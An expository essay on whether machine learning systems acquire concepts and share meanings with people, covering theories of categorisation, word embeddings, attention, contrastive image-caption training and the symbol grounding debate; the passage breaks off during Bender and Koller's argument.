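# How machine learning systems acquire concepts, and whether they can share meanings with people

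## What it means to have a concept and to share a meaning

A concept lets someone treat many different things as one kind and apply what they learned from some of them to a new one. Someone who knows that birds lay eggs will expect a bird species they have never seen to lay eggs too. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied concepts in adults, and have also asked whether infants and animals have them. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint, takes up the question for computer programs that learn from data, now that people use such programs to write essays and code. The dispute is about whether these programs have concepts at all, and whether their words mean the same as when people use them.

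A small child learns to call fire engines and strawberries "red" because adults have pointed at such things and named their colour. A person blind from birth learns the word from conversation and reading, and uses it in most of the same sentences, such as "blood is red" and "a red light means stop". A language model, which is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, has learned only from writing, and it also produces sentences in which ripe tomatoes are red and cucumbers are not.

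The three seem to have more in common than a stock of phrases. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review, reports that blind people acquire knowledge much like that of sighted people, even about things people usually learn about by looking. Many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) reports that in early language models trained only on text, the relations between internal representations of colour words partly matched those in CIELAB, a standard map of colours in which distance approximates difference to the eye. ("Grounding" usually means whatever connects a word to something other than more words, as sight connects "red" to the colour for the child.) Still, only the child can pick the red crayon out of the box. Whether the other two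 lack part of the concept, or have the concept and lack one way of applying it, depends on what a concept is.

### Categories, concepts and what words are about

A category is a set of things that a person or system treats alike, for example by giving them one name. If a child calls robins, ducks and bats "birds", these animals make up one of the child's categories. A concept is the internal state or ability that lets the child sort animals this way and infer things about them, for example that a bat will have feathers.

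The phrase "state or ability" covers two sides of an old dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, something like words in the head. Some philosophers reply that a concept is only an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and to make certain inferences about them. Others use "concept" for an abstract meaning that different thinkers can grasp. Most questions about machines can be asked in terms of any of these views.

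Most accounts of what it takes to have a concept require more than sorting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts gives the example of English speakers, who can hear "r" and "l" as different sounds without being able to think about the sound "r". Many theorists therefore add that a concept must combine freely with others. Someone who can think that the bird is hungry and that the cat is asleep should also be able to think that the cat is hungry.

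The extension of a word or concept is the set of things it correctly applies to. The extension of "bird" includes every penguin and no bats, even if a child thinks that bats are birds and penguins are not, so a person's category can differ from the extension of the word they use for it. Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and what it is about in the world. For example, "red" is about a colour and "bird" is about a kind of animal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that the phrase "picking out" can confuse reference with sorting. A thinker picks out a bird, in the sense of sorting, by judging that the thing in the tree is a bird, and that judgement may be wrong. The concept picks out birds in the sense of referring to them, which is why the judgement is wrong when the thing in the tree is a bat.

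Conceptual role is the part a concept plays in thought, given by its links to other concepts. The links for red include the facts that red is a colour, that it lies next to orange, and that a patch that is red all over is not green. Some versions of the idea also count links to perception and action, as when the sight of a red light leads a driver to think "red", and the thought leads the driver to brake. Whether these further links count matters a good deal for the blind speaker and the language model, because both have many of the links between words but lack the link from sight.

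### Definitions, prototypes and stored examples

Psychologists have given three classic accounts of what a person has in mind when they have a concept. Borderline cases, which draw competing judgments, are a good place to compare these accounts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on vagueness gives the examples of a container somewhere between a vase and a bowl, and of an elevator, which some people call a vehicle and others do not. Shades between red and orange are borderline cases of "red".

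The oldest account is that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that all members meet and nothing else does. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. If people sorted things by checking such conditions, borderline cases ought to be rare, but they are common. In Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy describes an experiment in which people just barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and just barely rejected sponges, with no obvious break anywhere between members and non-members. In another experiment, people answered such questions twice and changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. Definitions could still allow for borderline cases, because the conditions may themselves be vague (the age at which a boy becomes a man is unclear), but then the same problem arises for the concepts used in the definition.

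On the prototype account, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, a concept is a summary of what its members are usually like. The textbook chapter *Theories* describes it as a list of weighted features. For dogs, "short hair" might have a high weight, "long hair" a lower one and "hairless" a very low one. An animal's score rises for features it shares with the list and falls for mismatches, and if the total passes a threshold, the animal counts as a dog. We should therefore expect borderline cases, which are items whose totals fall near the threshold or that are about equally close to two categories, as the tomato is to fruit and vegetables. A person may give a different answer next week if they think of slightly different features.

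The same measure of likeness can explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, though both are clearly birds. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, proposed that as likeness increases, people keep rating an item as a better example, while their judgements of whether it is a member stay at "no", pass through a range of uncertainty and then level off at "yes". On this account, robins and penguins both have enough likeness for a clear "yes", but robins have more and so seem better examples.

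The stored-examples account does without the summary. A person's concept of dogs is the set of dogs they remember. They compare a new animal with each remembered animal, scoring each feature 1 for a match and some fraction for a mismatch. They multiply these scores to get the similarity to that animal, then add up the similarities for each category. All this happens quickly and without awareness. Because the person multiplies the feature scores, a few close matches outweigh many loose ones. In an example from *Theories*, an animal that closely resembles two remembered dogs gets a total of nearly 2 for "dog". If it also differs from each of 25 remembered possums on three features, at 0.25 each, it gets only 25 × 0.25³, or about 0.39, for "possum". A borderline item is about equally similar to remembered members and remembered non-members. The person chooses each category with a probability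 proportional to its total, so they might call an animal a raccoon 60 percent of the time and a skunk 40 percent. People who have met different examples should therefore draw their borders in different places.

Borderline cases count against definitions, but they don't show whether people use prototypes or stored examples. Experiments that compare those two have mostly favoured stored examples, according to Noba, but participants usually saw a few items over and over, which is rarely how people learn about things like squirrels. Many researchers now think that people use both, along with the occasional strict rule. But people don't decide what a word applies to by appearance alone. When a psychologist told people about a raccoon that had been dyed and surgically altered to look like a skunk, adults and children over four said it was still a raccoon.

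### Neural networks, embeddings and language models

People train modern learning systems on examples instead of writing definitions of concepts such as "bird" into them. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how the usual kind of system, an artificial neural network, works. The network consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights. If the task is to label photographs, the training program compares the network's output for a picture with the correct label, computes an error score and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many pictures, the network labels most new ones correctly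 too.

A network represents each word or image as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. Training tends to bring items that occur in similar settings close together, so "red" lies nearer to "orange" than to "Thursday". In a language model, the embedding also changes with context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" take up information from "class" as they pass through the layers. An embedding is a candidate for a concept only when the network relies on it to sort things and draw conclusions. Millière and Buckner caution that information can be present in a network's activity without affecting what the network does.

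Companies build a conversational language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. The training text often runs to trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To change that, engineers put it through a second stage, called posttraining. They first train it on sample requests paired with good replies. Then people rank different replies to the same request, and further training makes replies like the ones they preferred more likely. The finished system is therefore shaped by human approval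 and disapproval as well as by the statistics of text.

Millière and Buckner argue that a system's training goal does not fully describe what the system can do after training. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common inference that, because pretraining rewards predicting the next token, the finished model does nothing else. They are equally wary of taking good test results at face value, because a model may have seen the test items during training or may exploit some superficial regularity in them.

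Multimodal models are trained on text together with images, sound or other inputs. Many systems in everyday use are now multimodal, so text-only models are no longer typical. Text-only models are still useful test cases, much as blind speakers are, because they show what a learner can get from words alone.

### Sorting, reference and communication

People who ask whether a machine "understands" a word may be asking whether it sorts things as people do, whether its words are about anything, or whether a hearer takes a word to mean what the speaker means by it. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

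A machine on a farm can sort red tomatoes from green ones and agree with a human sorter every time, but few people would say that it means anything by this. A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests that even people who sort things the same way can refer to different things. Imagine a world just like this one, except that its rivers and drinking glasses contain a different substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Two people who are exactly alike inside, one in each world, would sort any sample the same way. But in Putnam's view, their words for the clear liquid refer to different substances, because what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

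A word can also keep its reference when a speaker applies it to the wrong things. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles will apply the word to a sore thigh. This is a mistake because the patient's word still refers to a disease of the joints. Similarly, about 8 percent of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness and confuse red with brown or green with grey, but *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* notes that such people can still name colours. When one of them says that a brown sock is red, other people take the remark as a false claim about redness.

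Two people can refer to the same thing and still fail to communicate. Babylonian astronomers had separate concepts of the evening star and the morning star and did not realise that both were Venus, so a listener would not have taken a remark about one to be about the other. People can also communicate without classifying everything the same way. Two people who disagree about whether a sponge is a kitchen utensil can still clear up a kitchen together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports one proposal, that speaker and hearer must share a referent and whichever information about it matters at the time. By that standard, a sighted engineer who tells a blind colleague that the warning light is red has communicated, because the colleague now knows that the machine has a fault. If the engineer asks for the red cable, the colleague understands the request but cannot carry it out unaided.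 Blind and sighted people's concepts can also differ in respect of size. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both groups agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

Suppose someone who has never seen a strawberry reads, in the output of a language model trained only on text, that strawberries are red. The reader has learned something true and could use it in a shop. But the model's sentence may have been about strawberries independently of the reader, or only because the reader connected it to them. Showing that the model groups fruit as people do would not settle which, because the tomato grader's classifications of tomatoes also match people's.

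How one closes that gap depends on what one thinks meaning is. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers often leave their assumptions about meaning unstated, even though these determine which evidence counts, so well-informed people study the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Four views have shaped the argument. The first is that text alone cannot supply meaning, because a learner who has only words never meets the things they are about. The second is that meaning lies in the relations among concepts, so what matters is whether a system's internal states are connected to one another as a person's are. The third is that meaning is reference, which a machine can inherit from the people whose words it learned from or acquire in training. The fourth is that meaning rests on experience, so fully grasping "red" depends on having seen red. This last view raises the question of how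 much of that experience words can pass on.

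## How learning systems form categories and word representations

Proponents of the four views disagree about learning systems, but they agree on how those systems are trained. A neural network starts with random weights and does not yet group things into categories. The categories it learns depend on the task engineers set it, such as naming the objects in photographs, guessing which words occur near each other, or matching pictures with captions. For some simple networks, researchers can now calculate the resulting embeddings directly from the training data.

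### Learning from labels

A classifier is a network that learns to give each input one of a fixed set of labels. Its last layer holds a list of weights for each label. To score "bird" for a photograph, the network takes the photograph's embedding h, multiplies it number by number with the weights for "bird" and adds up the results. This sum is the dot product of the two lists, written w_bird · h. For lists of a given length, it is largest when they point in the same direction. The network then turns the scores into probabilities:

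P(bird | photograph) = exp(w_bird · h) / (sum over all labels of exp(w_label · h))

The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the photograph shows a bird, the error score is −log P(bird | photograph). This is zero when the network assigns "bird" a probability of 1 and rises steeply as that probability approaches zero.

Each correction changes both sides of the dot product. The weights for "bird" shift towards the embedding of the bird photograph, and the weights for the other labels shift away from it. The earlier layers change too, so that the photograph's embedding fits the weights for "bird" better next time. If training succeeds, the last layer can separate the bird photographs from the rest.

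The network needs its earlier layers because the last one can only draw flat boundaries. Suppose it must sort ripe fruit from unripe, given whether each fruit is red (1) or not (0) and whether it is a tomato (1) or a blackberry (0). Tomatoes turn from green to red as they ripen, but blackberries turn from red to black. No weighted sum of the two numbers is high for both ripe fruits and low for both unripe ones, because redness indicates ripeness in tomatoes but unripeness in blackberries.

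Two units in an earlier layer solve the problem. One computes red + tomato − 1, the other computes 1 − red − tomato, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The first then outputs 1 only for red tomatoes and the second only for black blackberries, so the last layer only has to add the two outputs. Training can produce these units, or others that work as well, without anyone programming them in, because they lower the error.

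### Learning from the company words keep

Most text comes without labels, but a network can learn from which words occur together. The idea goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. To use it, one needs a measure of how strongly a word w goes with a context word c. The standard one is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

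PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

P(w, c) is the share of all word–context pairs in the text that consist of w and c. P(w) and P(c) are the shares that contain w and c, respectively. If w and c occur together as often as expected by chance, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. The PMI is positive if they occur together more often than that and negative if they do so less often.

Take a tiny collection of text with four nouns and two context words:

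| | fed | parked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| dog | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| car | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| truck | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

For "cat" with "fed", P(w, c) is 8/40 = 0.2, P(w) is 10/40 = 0.25 and P(c) is 20/40 = 0.5. The ratio is 0.2/(0.25 × 0.5) = 1.6, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 0.68 bits. For "cat" with "parked", the ratio is 0.05/0.125 = 0.4 and the PMI is −1.32 bits. "Cat" and "dog" both have the values (0.68, −1.32), while "car" and "truck" have (−1.32, 0.68). These values separate the animals from the vehicles, even if "cat" and "dog" never appeared in the same sentence.

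In this table, "cat" and "dog" have the same vector. Contexts such as "barked", "purred", "leash" or "litter tray" would distinguish them. Suppose the text also has "barked" four times with "dog" and once with "cat". There are now 45 pairs, and the PMI with "barked" is 1.36 bits for "dog" and −0.29 for "cat". The two vectors are still similar in the first two columns, but they are no longer identical.

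Word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns word vectors without first tabulating how often words occur together. It gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is context. The version that became standard takes a real pair from the text, such as "cat" and "fed", and makes k false pairs by combining "cat" with words drawn at random according to their frequency. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is the dot product of the word vector and the context vector. Training raises x for the real pairs and lowers it for the false ones.

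In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process settles. Each real occurrence of a pair pushes x up with a force of σ(−x), and each false one pushes it down with a force of σ(x). Write n(w, c) for the number of real occurrences, n(w) and n(c) for the two words' totals and N for the number of all pairs. The false pairs number k n(w) n(c)/N on average, so the forces balance when

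n(w, c) σ(−x) = k [n(w) n(c)/N] σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals exp(x), the solution is

x = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the first table, "cat" and "fed" occur together 8 times, compared with the 10 × 20/40 = 5 times expected by chance. With k = 1, exp(x) is therefore 8/5 and x is 0.47, which is the same PMI as before, in natural logarithms instead of bits. With k = 5, every value falls by 1.61. For both values of k, "cat" and "dog" have the same targets, so training gives them the same vector.

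The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every entry in the table, which in practice they don't. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With vectors of 1,000 numbers, the program came within about 6 to 7 percent of the best possible value of its objective. With 100 numbers, the gap was 8 to 39 percent, depending on k. Short vectors can't reproduce every entry exactly, so they record patterns that many words share.

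### Why broad distinctions come first

Networks learn some of these patterns faster than others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns the properties of four living things. Its input identifies a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and its output should list what that item has and can do. The canary and the salmon both move, but only the canary flies and only the salmon swims. The oak has bark and the rose has petals. The properties work like labels, except that an item can have several.

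The network is called a deep linear network because it has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds, without the nonlinear function that most networks apply at each unit. A single layer could compute everything this network can, but it would learn differently.

To see how, Saxe and colleagues broke down the table of items and properties into separate distinctions with a standard method, singular value decomposition. Each distinction has a strength s, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Animal versus plant is stronger than bird versus fish, because it involves all four items and not just two. Let a be the amount of a distinction that the network has learned, starting near 0 and ending at s. In their solution, a changes at these rates:

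Two layers: da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

One layer: da/dt = (s − a)/τ

The constant τ sets the pace of training. The extra factor a comes from depth, because training changes each layer in proportion to the weights already in the other. A distinction therefore grows slowly at first and then quickly. If it starts at a small value ε, the two-layer network learns it in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ln is the natural logarithm. Apart from the logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to the strength s. With one layer, the time is about τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on strength.

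Suppose the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 2, the distinction between birds and fish has a strength of 1, and the learned strength of each starts at 0.01. The two-layer network learns the broad distinction by 2.6τ and the fine one by 4.6τ. The one-layer network takes 5.3τ for the broad distinction and 4.6τ for the fine one, so it does not tend to learn the broad one first.

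The broad-to-fine order causes a temporary mistake. Once the two-layer network has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it treats the salmon partly like the canary. Its estimate that a salmon can fly therefore rises, then falls when it learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them. A one-layer network provably never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

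The same analysis measures an item's typicality by its position on the bird–fish axis after training. The network responds more strongly to items further from the middle. A sparrow would lie closer to the bird end than a penguin, and a rose would lie near the middle. An item's position is a weighted sum of its features, much as in the prototype account, but the statistics of the data determine the weights, so the theorist does not have to choose them.

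Learning systems acquire the strongest categories first, and these are not always the broadest. People usually learn and use the name "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin", and Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level like this can be the strongest if its categories differ sharply from one another. Word vectors provide a different kind of evidence for this.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the equations for a close approximation of word2vec. In place of PMI, their model learns from

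M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

For "cat" with "fed" this gives 0.46, close to the PMI of 0.47, and for "cat" with "parked" it gives −0.86 instead of −0.92. The two measures differ sharply for words that never occur together, such as "truck" and "barked". Their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, while M is only −2, which keeps absent pairs from dominating the result. In a test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", vectors computed directly from the table of M got 66.3 percent right, compared with 68.0 percent for word2vec itself and 8.4 percent for vectors from the plain PMI table.

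The approximate model learns one direction at a time, strongest first, and the formula for the waiting time has nearly the same form as the one for the deep linear network. The model was trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. The words closest to the first direction were names like "Tom", "Jones" and "David", and the paper labels this direction biography. The words closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "bay", "adjacent" and "located". By the hundredth direction, the nearest words had no obvious theme. The first distinctions the model learned were thus the main topics of an encyclopaedia, which has many articles about people, rather than the top branches of a scientific classification. Researchers have to measure when categories appear in large language models, which have many layers and nonlinear units, because no one can yet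 derive it this way.

### Analogies, circles and maps

The positions of word vectors often form regular patterns. In the most famous example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derive this from co-occurrence in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Suppose that being royal multiplies a word's chance of occurring near "throne" by some factor, and being female multiplies its chance of occurring near "she" by another. PMI is a logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the vector for "queen" is roughly the sum of a common part, a royal part and a female part. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves the royal part, and adding "woman" adds the common and female parts.

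Months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. January goes with February about as strongly as June goes with July, and December is next to January. Since the dot products of the vectors have to reproduce these figures, the months must lie so that distance depends only on the interval. In the two strongest dimensions, month number m therefore has the coordinates

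(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

multiplied by a constant, which places the twelve months around a circle like the hours on a clock. Weaker dimensions add finer ripples. Historical years, which do not wrap around, form an open curve by the same reasoning, and the strongest dimensions for the US states vary slowly across the map. The authors found these shapes in word vectors and inside large language models.

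When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from their Wikipedia table, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left May out of this analysis). The circle therefore doesn't just record lists of months. Each month also gets its place from the rest of the vocabulary, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" goes with December, for example, and "beach" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Analogies also still work when researchers remove pairs like "king" and "queen" from the text.

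Hues can form a circle as well. The circle shows that a network can recover from text how colours relate to one another, as the earlier comparison with the CIELAB map also suggested, but it does not connect the word "red" to how anything looks. Karkada and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they call this a form of perceptual grounding.

### One word in different sentences

Word2vec gives "bank" a single vector, which has to serve for both rivers and money. A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, also starts with one vector for each token but adapts it to the context, mainly through a step called attention. From the current vector of each token, the network computes three new ones by multiplying it with learned tables of weights. They are known as the query, the key and the value. The query of "bank" determines which other tokens it draws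 on, their keys determine how well they match, and their values are what they contribute. If q is the query of "bank" and k_j is the key of token j, the weight on that token is

weight_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / (sum over all available tokens m of exp(q · k_m / √d))

where d is the number of dimensions in a key. The network multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and adds the total to the vector of "bank".

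In this example with made-up numbers, word vectors have two dimensions, the first for finance and the second for water. The vector for "bank" starts at (1, 1) in both "The river burst its bank" and "The money left the bank". In the first sentence, "river" has a matching score of 3 and the four other tokens, including "bank" itself, have scores of 0, so the weight on "river" is exp(3)/(exp(3) + 4), or about 0.83. If the value of "river" is (−1, 1) and the other values are zero, "bank" moves to (0.17, 1.83). In the second sentence, "money" has the same score but a value of (1, −1), so "bank" moves to (1.83, 0.17).

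Real models do this many times in each layer, with vectors of thousands of numbers, and process the vectors further between attention steps. In models that predict the next token, a word's vector can include information only from the text up to that word, so "river" cannot affect the vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river".

The months show part of this process in a real model. "May" is also a common verb, and a single vector for both uses fits poorly into the circle of months. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model a prompt that made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became increasingly circular from layer to layer. They say that their theory, which deals with fixed word vectors, does not yet explain this.

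### Hierarchies as directions

Every bird is an animal, so if a network represents "bird" and "animal" as directions in its activity, those directions should be related. Park and colleagues proposed that a language model represents a bird as an "animal" part plus a "bird" part at right angles to it. One could then change the representation from a bird to a fish by moving at right angles to the "animal" part, leaving that part unchanged.

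Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that roughly this arrangement follows from counts of how often words occur together, and nothing else. They use WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "a bird is an animal". Words separated by fewer links tend to occur together more often. For instance, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". On average, the strength of co-occurrence falls exponentially with the number of links.

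A small hierarchy of words might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". If how often two words co-occur depends only on the number of links between them, the strongest direction in the word vectors has the same sign for all seven words, so it doesn't separate them into groups. The second strongest gives "animal", "bird" and "fish" one sign and "plant", "flower" and "tree" the other. Weaker directions separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the curve fitted to these words, the animal–plant direction has a strength of about 2.7 and the bird–fish direction about 1.8. In the 2025 analysis by Karkada and colleagues, a network learns stronger directions earlier, so a table of word counts would lead it to separate animals from plants before birds from fish, much as the table of properties did.

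Nava and Wyart report that the predicted pattern appeared in word2vec vectors for many such trees, and also in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In Gemma, they examined the unembeddings, the fixed vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. They conclude that a model can have a hierarchy in its geometry without any special mechanism for representing one. Their test covered only words that are single tokens in Gemma and have one sense among the words chosen, so it does not show what happens to ambiguous words in context.

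Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the intermediate layers, where context has its effect. They took names such as "Osaka" from five domains, including places, people and organisms, and trained a linear map from the model's activity for each item to its activity for the category above it, such as "Japan". They ran the map backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan". They then tested the method on branches of the hierarchies that were left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

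In four language models, the directions identified the right category for 53 to 98 percent of items, depending on the model and the domain. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the evaluation included only items that the models had already categorized correctly in a multiple-choice test. In one mistake, the method correctly classified a dolphin as a cetacean but then classified it as a fish.

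Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the models use the information that can be read from them this way, by altering the models' activity. For the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France from the activity at "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". Such changes worked in 12 to 75 percent of cases. The prediction for Hank Aaron changed from baseball player to soccer player, but the prediction for LeBron James remained basketball player. The largest gap was in Qwen3 14B, where the directions for organisms identified the right category 80 percent of the time but changed the prediction only 12 percent of the time. In that model, the method found directions that correlate with the category but mostly don't control the answer.

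### Pairing words with images

Everything so far has linked words to words, or items to labels from a fixed list. Contrastive learning on images and captions links pictures to free text. Models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, have one network that turns an image into an embedding and another that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The training program takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes this error score, or loss:

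L = −(1/N) × sum over i of log [ exp(u_i · v_i / T) / (sum over j of exp(u_i · v_j / T)) ]

Here u_i is the embedding of image i, and v_i is the embedding of its caption. The networks scale all embeddings to length 1, so the dot product u_i · v_i is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The top of the fraction is the score of the true pair. The bottom adds up the scores of image i with every caption in the batch, including its own, so the fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a low loss, as in the classifier, and dividing by N averages the loss over the batch. The program usually also computes a second loss for picking the right image given each caption, and averages the two.

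The temperature, T, sets how much small differences between dot products count. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a dot product of 0.9 with its own caption and 0.7 with a caption about a dog, and the batch contains only these two captions. With T = 1, the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. With T = 0.1, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. At a low temperature, the wrong captions closest to the image matter most, because those far from it add almost nothing to the denominator.

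Training lowers the loss by moving each image towards its own caption and away from the others. Word2vec does much the same with real and false word pairs, but here an image replaces one of the words. Karkada and colleagues (2025) note that a range of contrastive losses can be approximated in the way they approximated word2vec's, so that the model learns from how often two things occur together compared with chance. The pairs can come from the web, or they could be frames from a camera on a child's head and the words spoken at that moment.

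### What each route can learn only if the data contain it

Separating things that share a label does not improve a classifier's error score. If every poodle and terrier in the training set is labeled "dog", the network may still distinguish the two breeds, but it doesn't need to. The opposite problem arises when something irrelevant always appears with a label. If every photograph of a cow shows grass, a network can label cows correctly by detecting grass, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

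It is possible to say how much evidence a category needs in a simple case. Saxe and colleagues consider a data set of N_o items and N_f features, in which a category consists of K_o items that tend to share K_f features. Such a feature occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. They define the coherence of the category as

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If C is 1 or less, their network does not learn the category. Fairly small categories can exceed this threshold. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first bracket equal to 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish it from noise.

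A word's vector depends on the contexts in which people write it. "Hot" and "cold" occur with many of the same words, such as "water", "weather" and "drink", so their vectors can be close although the words are opposites. Separating them requires text with contexts that favour one of them, such as "steam" or "ice". Rare words pose a different problem. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compares how different models represent common English words and finds that the models agree more on the more frequent ones. The paper attributes this to noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as in ordinary statistical estimates. Halving the noise in a word's vector would therefore take four times as many occurrences.

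A transformer can resolve an ambiguity only if the prompt contains a clue and the model has learned in training what such clues mean. If the prompt is just the word "bank", attention has no context to use. Learning from captions has a similar limit. A model can match a photograph to "a cup to the left of a plate" just by recognising a cup and a plate, unless the training batch also contains a caption about a cup to the right of a plate. If such captions seldom appear in the same batch, the model can achieve a low loss without learning the difference between left and right, even though every photograph shows it.

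## The view that text alone cannot supply meaning

A learning system can pick up a distinction only if something in its training data depends on that distinction. Text contains the word "strawberry" but no strawberries, and some linguists, philosophers and psychologists conclude that no amount of text could teach a learner what the word means. They disagree about what such a learner lacks. It might be the ability to recognise a strawberry, access to what people intend to convey when they use the word, or an intention of its own to talk about strawberries. The remedy depends on which of these is missing. Photographs, for example, might help a system recognise strawberries without giving it any intention to talk about them.

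### The dictionary and the room

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how a computer's symbols could have a meaning of their own, and not just the meaning that people read into them. Suppose you want to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters you don't understand. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already speaks a language. Scholars who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they know another language and a lot about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

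Harnad's other example was the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he would not understand them. Harnad took this to show that the characters get their meaning from the readers outside the room, as the words in a book do. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the two arguments differ in scope. Searle also meant to rule out understanding in neural networks, whereas Harnad's target was programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought the problem had a solution.

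His solution was to connect some basic words to the senses. When someone sees a horse, they form what Harnad calls an iconic representation, an internal copy of the shape that the horse casts on the retina. Such copies let them judge how alike two horses look. But the copies are too numerous, and blend into one another too smoothly, to separate horses from donkeys. For that, the person needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from animals one might mistake for them. The name "horse" attaches to this feature detector. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn another word from a description:

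zebra = horse & stripes

They could then recognise the first zebra they ever saw. On this account, people can learn most of their vocabulary from other words, provided they learned some of it by perceiving things.

Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn the feature detectors from sensory input and feedback about names. Language models are also neural networks, but this doesn't make them grounded in his sense, because a text-only model receives only words as input. The word vectors described earlier come from records of which words occur together, so a learner that has only those vectors can relate words only to other words.

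### Bender and Koller's octopus

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to the communicative intents that people can use it to evoke. To understand the expression is to work out the intent.
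2. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
3. The training data of a language model contain only form.
4. A learner cannot work out a relation from data that show only one side of it.
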